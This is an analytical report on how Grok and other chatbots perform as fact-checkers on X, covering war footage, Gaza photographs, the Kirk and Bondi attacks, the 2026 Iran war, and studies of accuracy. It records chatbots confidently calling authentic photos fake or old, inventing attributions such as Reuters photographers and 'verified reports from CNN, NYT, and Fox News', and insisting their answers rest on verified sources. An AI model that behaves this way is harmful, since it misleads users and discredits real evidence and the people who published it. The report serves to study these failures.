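DFRLab's other example of inconsistency is less clear. Grok called the account @iraninarabic_ir "not an official Iranian government account" in one reply and "tied to Iran's government" in another. Both could be true, since a government can support an account without acknowledging it as its own. Still, users who saw only one reply would have formed very different impressions of the account depending on which one they saw. This mattered for the footage too, because a video may seem better supported if it appears to come from a government source.

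On 13 June, an X user claimed that Esmail Qaani was an Israeli asset and was safe in Israel. Qaani commands the Quds Force, the branch of Iran's Revolutionary Guards that operates abroad. The same user had posted the claim earlier as an April Fool's joke. This time it received more than four million views, and many people asked Grok about it. DFRLab examined over 170 of the replies and found that Grok consistently said it could not verify the claim.

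DFRLab presents Grok's refusal to give a verdict as a success, and it clearly did avoid false confirmations. Grok could arguably have gone further and called the story false. Atienza (2025) had done so in early April in *No, Iranian General Didn't Flee To Israel*, a fact-check for the American site Check Your Fact, because no news outlet had reported the story and no Israeli authority had confirmed it. Grok faced the same lack of evidence.

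By June, Qaani's whereabouts had become uncertain, and The New York Times had reported, citing an Iranian source, that an Israeli strike had killed him. On 24 June, videos appeared to show him at a rally in Tehran, according to The Jerusalem Post. Until then, "cannot verify" was a reasonable answer when users asked where he was. The accusation that he was an Israeli agent deserved more scepticism. Mentioning the April Fool's post would have given users a good reason to distrust the accusation, but DFRLab does not say whether Grok ever did so.

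Grok's replies about Qaani were more consistent than its replies about the airport video. It gave the same cautious answer well over a hundred times about a written rumour that no reliable source supported. One case is too few to conclude that it handles written claims better than video.

### The claim about Chinese military aid

On 14 June, anonymous X accounts also falsely claimed that a Chinese cargo plane had switched off its transponder, the device that broadcasts an aircraft's position, and flown secretly to Iran. They attached a screenshot from the flight-tracking site Flightradar24 with a plane icon above Iran, but no footage of the flight. Jackson Hinkle, a pro-Iranian commentator in Florida, went further and said that China had sent a cargo jet of military aid, in a post that received 688,300 views.

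Lin investigated the claim in *False Claim that China is Supporting Iran in the War* for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. The route in the screenshot belonged to Cargolux, a Luxembourg airline that regularly flies between China and Luxembourg and is partly owned by a Chinese state airline. NewsGuard looked up the flight numbers in Flightradar24's records and found that none of the flights had landed in Iran or crossed its airspace. Flightradar24's spokesman said the icon meant that the site no longer had data for the plane and was displaying a temporary estimate of its route. Cargolux also denied that any of its flights had entered Iranian airspace.

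Users on X asked Grok and Perplexity about the story, and Lin reports that both wrongly confirmed versions of it. NewsGuard's June audit (Talbot and Olson, 2025, in *AI False Claims Monitor*) quotes one reply from each bot, at least in a copy stored outside NewsGuard's own site. Perplexity wrote, "Multiple credible reports confirm that a Chinese cargo plane recently landed in Iran". Grok assumed the landing had happened and wrote that it "suggests a secretive operation, likely involving military equipment or sanctioned goods". Neither reply mentions that the plane might have gone somewhere else. NewsGuard does not say how many other replies there were or whether any of them were correct.

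NewsGuard blames the chatbots' errors partly on the press. The British newspaper The Telegraph reported the claim on 17 June, the Australian site News.com.au and others repeated it, and Talbot and Olson argue that this coverage flooded search results with the false story. But the coverage cannot explain the two replies on X, because both bots accepted the story before The Telegraph published it. Every post on X has a number that encodes the time of posting, and the numbers in NewsGuard's links date Grok's reply to 15 June and Perplexity's to 16 June. Perplexity's "credible reports" must have been something else, perhaps smaller sites or the original posts on X.

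On 20 June, NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots whether Flightradar24's data showed that China had sent cargo planes with military aid to Iran. Six repeated the claim as fact: DeepSeek, Meta AI, Gemini, Mistral, Pi and You.com. Grok and Perplexity were not among the six, although NewsGuard's *June 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) lists both among the chatbots it tests. A few days earlier, the same companies' reply bots on X had confirmed the claim. The test cannot establish why the ordinary chatbots did not repeat it, because the products and the questions differed and more information was available by 20 June.

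## Authentic pictures called old or fake, and errors in later crises

Most of the errors that fact-checkers documented in the wars of May and June 2025 were false confirmations. Grok also makes false denials, in which it labels an accurate post or an authentic picture as false, old or fabricated. The best-documented examples involve news agency photographs of hungry children in Gaza from the summer of 2025. Aid groups were warning of famine there, while Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said there was no starvation, so people on both sides treated the pictures as evidence.

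### The Gaza photographs

On 24 July 2025, the French newspaper Libération ran a photograph of a malnourished Palestinian child on its front page. X users soon accused the paper of reusing a picture taken in Yemen in September 2016, according to *Starvation in Gaza driving misinformation on social media, press* (2025), a fact-check by the Portuguese news agency Lusa.

The child was two-year-old Yazan Abu Ful, and photographers from three agencies had photographed him at the Shati refugee camp in Gaza City that month. Libération used a picture that Omar al-Qattaa took for AFP on 23 July. Jehad Alshrafi photographed Yazan for the Associated Press (AP) on the same day, and Lusa traced a third picture to a photographer for the Turkish agency Anadolu. DW notes that Yazan reportedly has a genetic disease as well as malnutrition, which is relevant to what the pictures prove but not to where or when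 they were taken.

US senator Bernie Sanders shared two of the AP photographs in a post that called Netanyahu's denial a lie. When a user asked Grok what year the images were from, it answered that they were from 2016, showed "malnourished children in a hospital in Hodeida, Yemen", and did not depict current events in Gaza. DW found that users then flooded the replies to Sanders with this answer, and that Grok repeated it in other languages, including French. *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot* (Atkinson, 2025) reports that the claim also spread to Facebook.

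Grok may not have started the rumour. Helena Ferro Gouveia, a Portuguese international affairs analyst, had posted that a picture of Yazan came from Yemen. When Lusa asked her about it, she said she got the information from a journalist at the German newspaper Bild and that Grok had also validated it. She accepted that the journalist might have been mistaken. In her case, Grok looked like a second, independent source for a claim that was already circulating.

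One user showed Grok other photographs of the same family several times, apparently without success, but a French user got it to admit the error.

The second photograph shows a girl in a crowd, pleading for food. Abdel Kareem Hana took it for AP on 26 July at a community kitchen in Gaza City. It is one of a set of 11 pictures, another of which shows the same girl from a different angle. An X account posted the photo with a correct description on 27 July, and X counted more than five million views of the post. Dirga (2025) collected Grok's replies in *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo*, for the Australian agency AAP. One user asked whether the picture was from 2014 and whether the account was a propagandist. Grok answered yes and wrote that the photo showed a girl from Iraq's Yazidi minority fleeing the Islamic State group, "per Reuters and multiple fact-checks".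 It added that the account's supposed error was in line with propaganda tactics, though the intent was unclear.

Grok told another user that Reuters photographer Rodi Said had taken the picture on 11 August 2014. The reply quoted by DW gave the date as 10 August. Dirga checked Said's work and found that he had photographed Yazidi refugees that month, including a girl of similar age and features, but none of his pictures matched the one from Gaza. Grok had apparently linked the Gaza picture to a real photographer and a real event that were unrelated to it.

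Grok corrected itself after other users objected and added context notes. At 2.59 a.m. on 28 July, it credited Hana, gave the right date and place, and wrote that "no 2014 match exists for this image". About 30 hours later, it again told a user that the image was "confirmed as a Yazidi girl fleeing ISIS in Iraq, not Gaza". X did not respond to AAP's request for comment.

The same thing happened a few days later with a picture of nine-year-old Mariam Dawwas, whom al-Qattaa had photographed in her mother's arms in Gaza City on 2 August. Orsini and Mahieddine (2025) report in AFP's *Grok, is that Gaza?* that Grok said the picture showed Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old Yemeni girl, in October 2018. Aymeric Caron, a left-wing French member of parliament, had posted the photograph, and X users accused him of spreading disinformation. When a user challenged Grok, it replied, "I do not spread fake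 news; I base my answers on verified sources." It eventually acknowledged the mistake, but the next day it again said the photograph was from Yemen.

Grok's corrections in these cases were new replies to particular users and left its earlier replies unchanged. AAP, AFP and DW do not report that X removed any of the earlier replies. Louis de Diesbach, a researcher in technology ethics, told AFP that explaining an error to a chatbot doesn't necessarily change its next answer, because its training data and tuning remain the same. That fits Grok's return to errors it had already corrected, but the explanation is incomplete because Grok also searches for information. With the fake airport video in June, Grok's answers changed almost at once when a Community Note appeared under the post.

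Adam Berry, an AI researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, suggested to AAP that Grok's system prompt might have played a part. In the published version, xAI instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. If Grok applied this to a news agency's caption, it may have discounted the best evidence it had. But the prompt can't be the whole explanation, because AFP also showed Mariam's photograph to Le Chat, a chatbot that the French company Mistral trains partly on AFP articles, and it too placed the photograph in Yemen.

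Users had some reason to ask about pictures from Gaza. In the same fact-check, Lusa examined a video, shared by Palestinian channels, of a baby supposedly too weak from hunger to cry. A paediatrician at a hospital in Timergara, Pakistan, confirmed that the baby was a patient there. A useful checker had to reject that video and accept the photographs, which a reverse image search traced to the agencies' records within minutes.

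### Los Angeles, Utah and Bondi Beach

Grok had already made this kind of mistake in June 2025, when President Trump sent the National Guard to Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids. On 9 June, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted two photographs of troops sleeping on a crowded floor. The San Francisco Chronicle had published them the same day, citing a source directly involved in the deployment. beSpacific's *AI Chatbots Are Making LA Protest Disinformation Worse* quotes Grok telling a user that the photos "likely originated from Afghanistan in 2021". When another user pointed out that they had first appeared in the Chronicle, Grok replied that it had checked the newspaper's claims and that the pictures were probably from the US Capitol in 2021.

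ChatGPT made a similar but more detailed mistake. An early reply to Newsom included a screenshot of a ChatGPT answer that named a photo set on a US military image service and gave the dates when the picture was supposedly taken and posted. Tuquero (2025) searched that service for *How AI chatbots falsely described photos Gavin Newsom shared of sleeping troops*, a fact-check for the American site PolitiFact, and found neither photograph. Reverse image searches found no copy from before 9 June. The Pentagon later confirmed that the pictures were authentic, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fake videos, photos turn Los Angeles protests into hotbed of misinformation*. The user who had posted the ChatGPT answer withdrew it after seeing the Chronicle's story. Tuquero reports no correction from Grok and no comment from X.

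On 10 September 2025, a gunman killed Charlie Kirk, a right-wing American activist, at Utah Valley University. Authentic videos of the shooting spread on X, and users asked Grok about them. Engadget's *Grok claimed the Charlie Kirk assassination video was a 'meme edit'* reports that when a user asked whether Kirk could have survived, Grok answered that he "takes the roast in stride with a laugh" and "survives this one easily". When another user objected that Kirk had been shot in the neck, Grok did not change its answer. In other replies, it called the footage satire and said Kirk was "fine and active as ever".

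NewsGuard's *After Kirk Assassination, AI 'Fact Checks' Spread False Claims* (2025) also quotes a reply in which Perplexity's bot falsely denied Kirk's death: "It appears the original tweet contains some misinformation, as Charlie Kirk is still alive." NewsGuard blames such errors on the chatbots' tendency to answer confidently even when they lack reliable real-time information. It may have been scarce when Grok first replied, but Perplexity's bot posted this on 11 September, the day after Kirk's death, when any news search would have found the story. The forensics specialist Hany Farid examined several of the Kirk videos and found no sign of manipulation.

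Grok also confirmed a false rumour about the killer. It named Michael Mallinson, supposedly a registered Democrat from Utah, as the suspect "based on verified reports from CNN, NYT, and Fox News". None of these outlets had reported this. Mallinson is a 77-year-old retired banker who lives in Toronto and was there at the time. X and Perplexity did not reply to NewsGuard's questions about the errors.

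On 14 December 2025, two gunmen attacked a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney and killed 15 people. The best-known video, which large news organisations and the authorities in Sydney verified, shows a bystander, Ahmed al Ahmed, wrestling a gun from one of the attackers. Grok described it as an old clip of a man "climbing a palm tree in a parking lot". *The Bondi Beach terror attack*, from the European Broadcasting Union's EBU Spotlight, gives a longer version of the reply, in which Grok added that the video might be staged and that its authenticity was uncertain, but this doubt applied only to the event Grok had made up. Silk (2025), in *Misinformation exploits confusion, grief after Bondi attack*, reports that X users attached a note to the reply, calling it misleading and confirming that the video was real.

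AFP found further errors, listed in The Standard's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting*. Grok said a picture of al Ahmed showed an Israeli hostage whom Hamas had held for more than 700 days, and that another scene from the attack came from a cyclone earlier that year. It withdrew the cyclone answer after a user pressed it to look again. It also labelled an authentic photograph of a survivor with blood on his face "staged" or "fake". Users shared this answer to support the claim that he was a "crisis actor", someone paid to play a victim. xAI responded to AFP's request for comment with an automatic reply that read "Legacy Media Lies."

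EBU Spotlight describes an error with a clearer cause than the palm tree claim, which has no known source. A website posing as an Australian news outlet claimed that the man who had disarmed the attacker was an IT professional called Edward Crabtree, and Grok repeated the name. The Belgian broadcaster RTBF found that somebody had registered the site's address on the day of the attack.

### The 2026 war with Iran

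The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and on the first day a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities said around 170 people were killed, most of them children. Videos from the site reached X within hours.

*Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?* (Chandra, 2026), an article for BOOM, traces Grok's answers about one such video. Grok first told a user that the video showed the aftermath of the Taliban attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan, in December 2014. When asked for proof, it linked to an NBC report from that year, whose footage looked nothing like the video. When a user pointed this out, Grok replied that the two were identical, down to a silver car, and that no US or Israeli strike had hit a school in Iran.

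To other users, it said the video came from Kabul, where the Islamic State group had attacked a girls' school in May 2021. It argued that news of the Minab strike came only from Iranian state media. Caution about that source was reasonable but did not justify placing the footage in Kabul. Within about a day, Grok was correctly telling some users that the video came from Minab. By then, the investigative reporter Nilo Tabrizy had matched the building to its coordinates.

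When users accused Grok of lying, it replied that it was "just updating on verification" and mentioned an initial confusion with the Kabul footage. By then, supporters of Israel and the United States had used the Kabul verdict to accuse news organisations of spreading false information, according to El Colombiano's *Alucinaciones de la IA Grok y verificación periodística desatan polémica*, which relies on the Spanish agency EFE. Chandra reports no comment from xAI.

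*Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it for Iran War Content*, by the Persian-language fact-checking organisation Factnameh, reviews more of Grok's replies about the war. It includes the Peshawar error and another about photographs of freshly dug graves for the victims from Minab. Grok told some users that the graves were in Jakarta, Indonesia, and gave others a different explanation.

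Pro-government Iranian accounts shared a video of destruction and claimed it showed damage from Iranian strikes on Israel. The video showed an earlier Israeli strike in Gaza. Grok contradicted the caption but also got the place and date wrong, identifying the video as recent footage from Tehran.

Another video, made with AI, showed people standing around a life-size cardboard cutout of Mojtaba Khamenei, the son of Iran's supreme leader, and pledging allegiance to him. Grok told some users that the video was fabricated but treated it as real when others asked. Factnameh does not count the replies of each kind, so the case does not show which answer was more common.

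Grok's answers also varied with the language of the question. In one AI-generated video, missiles rain down on a supposed Israeli city, with no sound on impact. Asked in English, Grok called it real footage of Iranian strikes and gave a date. Asked in Arabic, it said the video had nothing to do with Iran and linked it to Gaza. Alex Mahadevan, who directs the media literacy project MediaWise, told Factnameh that Grok guesses what an image shows partly from the wording of the question. He recommends asking it only to describe what is visible or to read out text. But when users asked Grok to read the English words on a missile in an edited AI image, "In memory of Epstein Island victims", it answered "Death to Israel".

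Grok made both kinds of error about a fire near Glasgow Central Station in March 2026. An X user posted a video of the fire with a caption saying it showed Tel Aviv, and Grok agreed. When another user asked about a genuine photograph of the fire, Grok repeatedly called it AI-generated. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) matched the video to a copy the BBC had also used and located the photograph on a street near the station. Grok later apologised and accepted that it had misidentified the video. xAI had not answered Full Fact's request for comment by publication.

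Several chatbots still gave false answers in tests that Full Fact published in August 2026. In late September, Grok repeatedly said that an altered photograph from Trump's White House dinner for Xi Jinping was authentic, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026). ChatGPT and Gemini rejected the same picture, and Microsoft's Copilot said it lacked the evidence to decide.

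### The replies in which Grok cited Factnameh

Grok also gave accurate answers during the war, some of which drew on Factnameh's work. ASL19, the organisation behind Factnameh, collected Grok's replies that mentioned Factnameh between 27 August 2025 and 27 August 2026. It found three on 27 February, the day before the war, then 147 on 28 February and 214 on 1 March. By 8 April, when a ceasefire took effect, the total was 560, in 17 languages.

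These replies were mainly about the Minab strike. Factnameh had traced key footage to the school while other accounts were claiming that it came from Afghanistan or Pakistan, and Grok repeatedly passed on Factnameh's findings. In the same few days, Grok told some users that the footage was real and others that it showed Peshawar or Kabul. ASL19 also links to replies in which Grok used Factnameh's fact-checks to answer questions about AI-generated images.

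ASL19's count helps balance the case reports, but it has the opposite bias, because a reply that cites a professional fact-checker is more likely than most to be right. ASL19 does not say how many of the 560 replies were right, and it has an interest in showing that Factnameh's work reaches people. The numbers are also small. In June 2025, DFRLab counted more than 110,000 posts a day by Grok in three languages alone. If Grok was about as active in March 2026, the 214 replies on the busiest day were roughly 0.2% of its output.

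ASL19 concludes that fact-checkers should make their articles easier for chatbots to find. It cites a global survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organisations said they block AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, and another 22.6% did not know whether they do. If a site blocks the crawler that a chatbot's search depends on, the chatbot may never retrieve the fact-check. This advice can help once someone has published a check, but it would not have prevented the errors about the Gaza photographs, because the agencies' own records were already online.

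### The harm done by a false denial

When a chatbot wrongly calls an authentic picture old or fake, it leads people to dismiss real evidence and usually turns them against whoever provided it. In the Gaza cases, users accused Libération and Caron of deceiving the public, though both had published authentic pictures. Grok also told a user that an account with an accurate caption was spreading misinformation.

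After Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of the graves in Minab, some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora called it AI-generated, leaving bereaved families to prove that their children had died (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026, *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*). Later verification confirmed the photograph. Alimardani and Rigot argue that such accusations influence people even when they are later disproved, because they create an "interval of doubt" in which people form their view of the event.

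Researchers have called this the liar's dividend since 2018. As fakes become more convincing, people who want to escape blame can more easily dismiss real evidence as fake. Those people usually have an obvious interest in doing so, but Grok does not, which is probably why users quoted its verdicts against Sanders and Libération rather than stating their own disbelief.

The two kinds of error can also reinforce each other. In April 2026, a pro-Israel commentator posted an AI-generated image of blood-soaked streets in Tehran as a picture of the government's killing of protesters that January. Fact-checkers exposed it. Alimardani and Rigot write that the fake then helped the Iranian government cast doubt on all documentation of the killings. A chatbot that confirms such an image may therefore harm the same people as one that rejects a real photograph.

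Wrongly calling an authentic picture old or fake is often harder to correct than accepting a false one, though neither error is clearly worse in general. A fake video of an attack could provoke retaliation, and dismissing a real one could delay help. One earlier copy is enough to expose miscaptioned footage, but defending an authentic picture requires showing who took it, where and when. AP and AFP could do that for Gaza because they had named photographers and dated archives. The people who sent the human rights group WITNESS photographs of blood on a pavement in Shiraz in January 2026 had pointed their phones at the ground because they risked being seen if they raised them higher. Their pictures contain few landmarks to check, and they can't safely vouch for them in public.

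## What studies of live replies show about accuracy

Fact-checkers mostly publish reply bots' errors, so their case reports can't be used to estimate how often the bots are right. Three research teams have collected large numbers of the bots' replies, both right and wrong, from public posts on X. Only one team compared the bots' verdicts with those of human fact-checkers. Another compared Grok with a second language model, and the third studied how people use Grok without measuring its accuracy.

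### Who asks, and how often the two bots agree

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) tried to collect every English-language fact-check request that users sent to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. The total has changed as the team revised the paper. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reported almost 1.4 million requests from an early version, and the February 2026 version has 1,671,841. The newest version, from September 2026, has two more authors and a new title, *Fact-checking using AI*. Wack and Warren report that it has 1,555,275 requests and that the team excluded roughly 5% of answers as humorous. Such exclusions, and the choice of which wordings count as a request, can change the total by a hundred thousand or more.

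In the February version of Renault and colleagues' paper, fact-check requests make up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots, less than half the 17.8% that Bobek and colleagues classed as verification. The two shares measure somewhat different things, because Bobek and colleagues had a language model judge the purpose of each prompt, in any language, while Renault and colleagues counted requests in English.

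People who ask Grok for fact-checks are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse is true for Perplexity. Users from both parties more often ask about posts by Republicans, and both bots more often rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Renault and colleagues note that earlier research found the same pattern in ratings by professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary people. This makes it less likely that the difference comes from the bots alone, although the bots and the human raters could share a bias.

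When users tagged both Grok and Perplexity under the same post, the bots gave the same rating 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false. In the remaining third or so, one rated the claim true or false and the other gave a rating in between.

The contradictions give a minimum error rate even without a human judge. A claim cannot be both true and false, so at least one bot was wrong on 13.6% of the shared posts, which makes the average error rate for the two bots at least 6.8%. The real rate must be higher, because this minimum leaves out every post on which both bots made the same mistake.

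### Agreement with human fact-checkers

For the February version, the team also had human fact-checkers rate a sample of 100 posts. The live Grok bot's ratings agreed with theirs 54.5% of the time, and the live Perplexity bot's did 57.7% of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with each other significantly more often, 64.0% of the time. API versions of Grok (the same company's models, reached directly by software) did better than the bot on X, and their rate of agreement with the fact-checkers did not differ significantly from the rate among the fact-checkers themselves.

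The September version has a larger sample and a much smaller gap. According to Wack and Warren, three hired professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts that both Grok and Perplexity had answered, using the categories true, false and uncertain. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time.

The gap between Grok and the humans shrank from 9.5 percentage points to 1.4. More than half of that change came from the fact-checkers, whose agreement with each other fell by 4.7 points, while Grok's agreement rose by 3.4. Both changes could be due to chance. If each post counts once, the margin of error for a percentage near 55 is about ten points either way in a sample of 100 posts and about seven in a sample of 188.

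It is also unclear whether the newer figure of 57.9% describes the Grok that answered on X or a version that the researchers queried through the API, since "Grok-3" could mean either. Wack and Warren describe the sample as posts that both bots had answered, which fits the live bot, but they do not say so outright. The February figures of 54.5% and 57.7% are for the live bots, and the team reported the API versions separately. If the 57.9% came from the API, the February figure for Grok would still be the best available estimate for the replies that X users saw.

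### Why 58% agreement does not mean 42% error

The agreement rate is the share of posts on which two judges give the same verdict. It would equal one judge's accuracy only if the other were always right, and fact-checkers who disagree with each other on four posts in ten can't all be right every time.

Suppose two fact-checkers and a bot rate the same 100 posts as true, false or uncertain. The fact-checkers agree on 60 posts and disagree on 40. Comparing the bot with each fact-checker gives 200 comparisons:

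| Posts | The two fact-checkers | The bot | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | agree | gives the same verdict | 90 |
| 15 | agree | gives a different verdict | 0 |
| 26 | disagree | sides with one of them | 26 |
| 14 | disagree | sides with neither | 0 |

The bot has 116 matches out of 200, or 58%. If the fact-checkers are right whenever they agree, the bot is certainly wrong on only 15 posts. On the 40 disputed posts, at least one fact-checker is wrong, and the bot might be right on all of them or none, so it made between 15 and 55 errors in total. The figure of 42 falls within that range, but the agreement rate doesn't make it more likely than any other number there. Even a bot that never made a mistake could reach at most 80% in this example, because it can match only one of two fact-checkers who disagree.

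A bot that agrees with fact-checkers about as often as they agree with each other may still make worse mistakes. Two fact-checkers might differ over whether thin evidence makes a claim false or merely uncertain, while a bot might call a fabricated video real, yet each counts as one disagreement. The headline percentages do not show how often the bot said "true" where the fact-checkers said "false", which readers would need to know to compare how serious the errors were.

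### A quick answer that few people see

Bobek and colleagues studied how people use Grok on X. They searched for Grok's replies minute by minute from 7 March to 28 May 2025, then retrieved the prompt behind each reply and the post it referred to. They collected 169,137 complete exchanges about 69,157 posts. Gemma 3, a language model from Google, sorted the prompts by purpose. It classified 36.6% as requests for information, the largest category, and 17.8% as requests for verification. The verification figure is approximate because Gemma 3's average balanced accuracy was 0.767 when two research assistants checked 500 of its labels. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to prompts that belong in a category and those that don't.

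Grok took a median of 2.68 minutes to reply. By early 2026 the median was down to 59 seconds, at least for the plainly worded requests that Wack and Warren collected. Users took much longer to ask. Verification requests came a median of about six hours after the queried post, later than any other kind of request, so many readers have typically seen a post before Grok replies.

Few people see the answers. In Bobek and colleagues' sample, the median reply had 44 impressions (the number of times X displayed it) and no likes, reposts or replies. Most users tried Grok only once during the study period.

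A median describes the typical reply but doesn't show the rare ones that spread. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GrokSet*, collected 182,707 threads involving Grok from March to early October 2025. Grok's posts averaged 38.8 likes and human users' posts averaged 54.5, leaving out the post that started each thread. An average of 38.8 is compatible with a median of zero, for example if 99 replies have no likes and one has 3,880. The two samples also differ, because *@GrokSet* excludes threads with fewer than two turns and so may contain livelier conversations.

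Researchers estimated that, within the same thread, Grok's posts drew 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies than humans' posts. They suggest that people use Grok as a tool and have little wish to applaud it. Likes and impressions on Grok's original reply also don't capture everyone who sees its answer. For example, users copied Grok's wrong answer about the Gaza photographs into other threads, and the original reply's count would not include people who read it there.

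So most wrong verdicts probably mislead the person who asked and perhaps a few dozen onlookers. A small number reach far more people, and fact-checkers are most likely to hear about those.

### What users doubted in early 2026

Wack and Warren instead asked how often the posts that people doubt are true. They took a random 10% sample of the replies on X in January and February 2026 that tagged Grok and contained "is this true", "is this correct", "factcheck this" or "fact-check this". The sample contained 47,899 queries, which implies that users sent about 8,000 requests a day using those phrases alone.

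The researchers then left out posts that had disappeared or were themselves replies. For the remaining 29,294 posts, they recovered 30,390 of Grok's answers. A Claude model coded the verdict in each answer. Two people coded 100 of the answers independently, and when both a person and Claude saw a true or false verdict, they agreed 96% to 97% of the time. This agreement shows that Claude could identify Grok's verdicts, but not whether those verdicts were correct.

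Among posts that received a true or false verdict, Grok judged 51.4% true. Among all posts with an answer, it called 40.0% true and 37.9% false, gave a mixed verdict on 20.0%, and declined to judge 2.1%. In the 100 answers, the two human coders counted 7 and 6 refusals and Claude counted 1, so the share of declined verdicts may be several times higher. Even then, Grok would decline less often than a professional desk would when it could not trace footage.

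The 51.4% share of true verdicts does not measure Grok's accuracy, since a bot that tossed a coin would also call about half the posts true. Wack and Warren therefore had Perplexity's search model, sonar, judge the posts from 600 of the queries, 200 for each of Grok's true, false and mixed verdicts. Where sonar reached a clear judgement, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's true verdicts and 79.8% of its false ones. Of the 167 mixed-verdict posts that sonar could resolve, it found the central claim accurate in 100, so Grok often gave mixed verdicts on claims that were basically correct.

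Wack and Warren's agreement rate of roughly four verdicts in five is far higher than the 52.6% that Renault and colleagues found for the two live bots, mostly because it leaves out Grok's mixed verdicts and the posts that sonar could not resolve. If those count as disagreements, the two models agreed on 294 of the 600 records, or 49%. The sample deliberately included many mixed verdicts, and correcting for that raises the figure to a little under 60%. The same correction puts direct contradictions at about 13%, almost exactly the share that Renault and colleagues found a year earlier with a different sample.

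Wack and Warren also calculated what the share of true posts would be if sonar were always right. With *p* as the share of Grok's verdicts that were "true", *a* as sonar's agreement with those verdicts and *b* as its agreement with the "false" ones, the share is

p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

The first term covers true posts that Grok called true, and the second covers true posts that it called false. The calculation here counts each query separately, which makes *p* 46.9%, because false posts attracted more questions. The result is 50.2%, with a 95% interval from 46.3% to 54.3%. Grok's errors in the two directions nearly cancel out, so about half of the doubted posts could well be true even if it misjudged one in five.

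Checking answers against a second model is less reliable than having a person investigate the claim. Both models search the web, and if they find the same false report, they will agree on a wrong answer. Wack and Warren acknowledge that such shared errors would make the agreement rates overstate accuracy. The check also covers hardly any of the chatbots' errors on posts about the wars, because Sonar could not see pictures or videos. It received only a post's text, date and author, and a note if a picture or video was attached.

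The sample of posts is probably biased too. About one in nine queried posts was no longer available when the researchers looked for them in August 2026. People and platforms remove posts for many reasons, but exposed fakes seem more likely to be removed than accurate posts, so the estimated share of true posts may be somewhat too high.

Grok named a source or gave a link in 30.4% of its answers, but that figure overstates how much help readers got in judging a verdict for themselves. It includes answers that only mention a news outlet or an institution, which may not support the verdict. For example, Grok named Reuters when it wrongly said that the girl in the Gaza photograph was a Yazidi.

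### Compared with Community Notes

Two studies, one by Bobek and colleagues and one by Wack and Warren, matched the posts users asked chatbots about with public Community Notes data. The chatbots and Community Notes covered very different numbers of posts.

| | Bobek and colleagues, spring 2025 | Wack and Warren, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Queried posts | 69,157, with requests of any kind | 29,294, with verification requests |
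| Posts with any note | 4.9% (about 10% for verification) | 15.6% |
| Posts with a displayed note | 2.2% for verification | 3.3% |
| When displayed notes appeared (median) | 21 hours after the post | 7.3 hours after the first query |

The newer sample had about thirty Grok answers for every post with a displayed note. Weighting posts by likes raises the share with a displayed note, but only to 5.3%, because contributors write more notes on popular posts. Indicator also reports that users have been writing fewer notes since Grok arrived.

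The bots and Community Notes mostly agreed on the posts that both judged. The bots rated as true 21% to 28% of the posts that Community Notes had found misleading, according to the first version of the work by Renault and colleagues (December 2025), as cited in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026). Wack and Warren's numbers suggest a similar rate. Among posts with a displayed note, Grok called 152 true and about 650 false, so it disagreed with the note on about 19% of them.

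Some of these conflicts are only apparent. When a post states a correct fact in a misleading way, a note can object to the impression it gives, and Grok can call the claim true without contradicting the note. Wack and Warren had Claude sort the 171 notes on the 152 posts by their objection. Of these notes, 57.3% called the central claim false, which contradicts Grok directly. Another 37.4% did not dispute the central claim but objected to its framing, missing context, a minor detail, or a statement that was accurate but had since become outdated. One note included the words "the core story is true". No human checked Claude's sorting. If it is roughly right, Grok and the displayed notes disagreed about the central claim on around one post in nine.

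Only a little of the agreement in this sample can have come from Grok reading the notes, as it evidently did with the fake airport video in June 2025. The researchers used Grok's first true or false verdict for each post, and X displayed a note before the first query on only 5.7% of the posts that had one. Grok and the raters may still have relied on the same news reports.

The comparison with Community Notes covers few of the posts that people doubt. X displays a note only when enough contributors take an interest and people with opposing views agree, which is easier when a claim is clearly wrong. Grok's record may therefore be better on these posts than on obscure or contested ones. The comparison also can't measure well how often Grok calls true posts false, because X does not display notes that call a post accurate.

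### How the averages fit with the case reports

The studies suggest that Grok's verdict on a typical post that users doubt is right more often than wrong. The case reports describe it repeatedly misjudging war footage, sometimes when evidence against its verdict was easy to find. Both can be true because typical requests aren't about war footage.

Wack and Warren classified the answered queries by what they were about. In 89.8% it was whether a stated fact was true, in 4.6% whether somebody had really said the quoted words, and in only 5% whether a picture or video was authentic. Because so few queries are about media, a bot can have a low overall error rate even if it is often wrong about pictures and videos, the material that fact-checkers worry about. Suppose a bot is wrong on 10% of ordinary claims and on half of all pictures and videos. Out of 1,000 requests, 50 of them about media,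 it would make 95 errors on the ordinary claims and 25 on the media, an error rate of 12%. If it got every picture and video wrong, the rate would still be only 14.5%.

The mix of requests is very different in some threads. Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds* looked at 434 replies that tagged Grok under Governor Newsom's post with the photographs of sleeping troops. Nearly 68% of the requests concerned the images, mainly whether they were authentic. The same hypothetical bot would be wrong on 37% of the requests in a thread like that.

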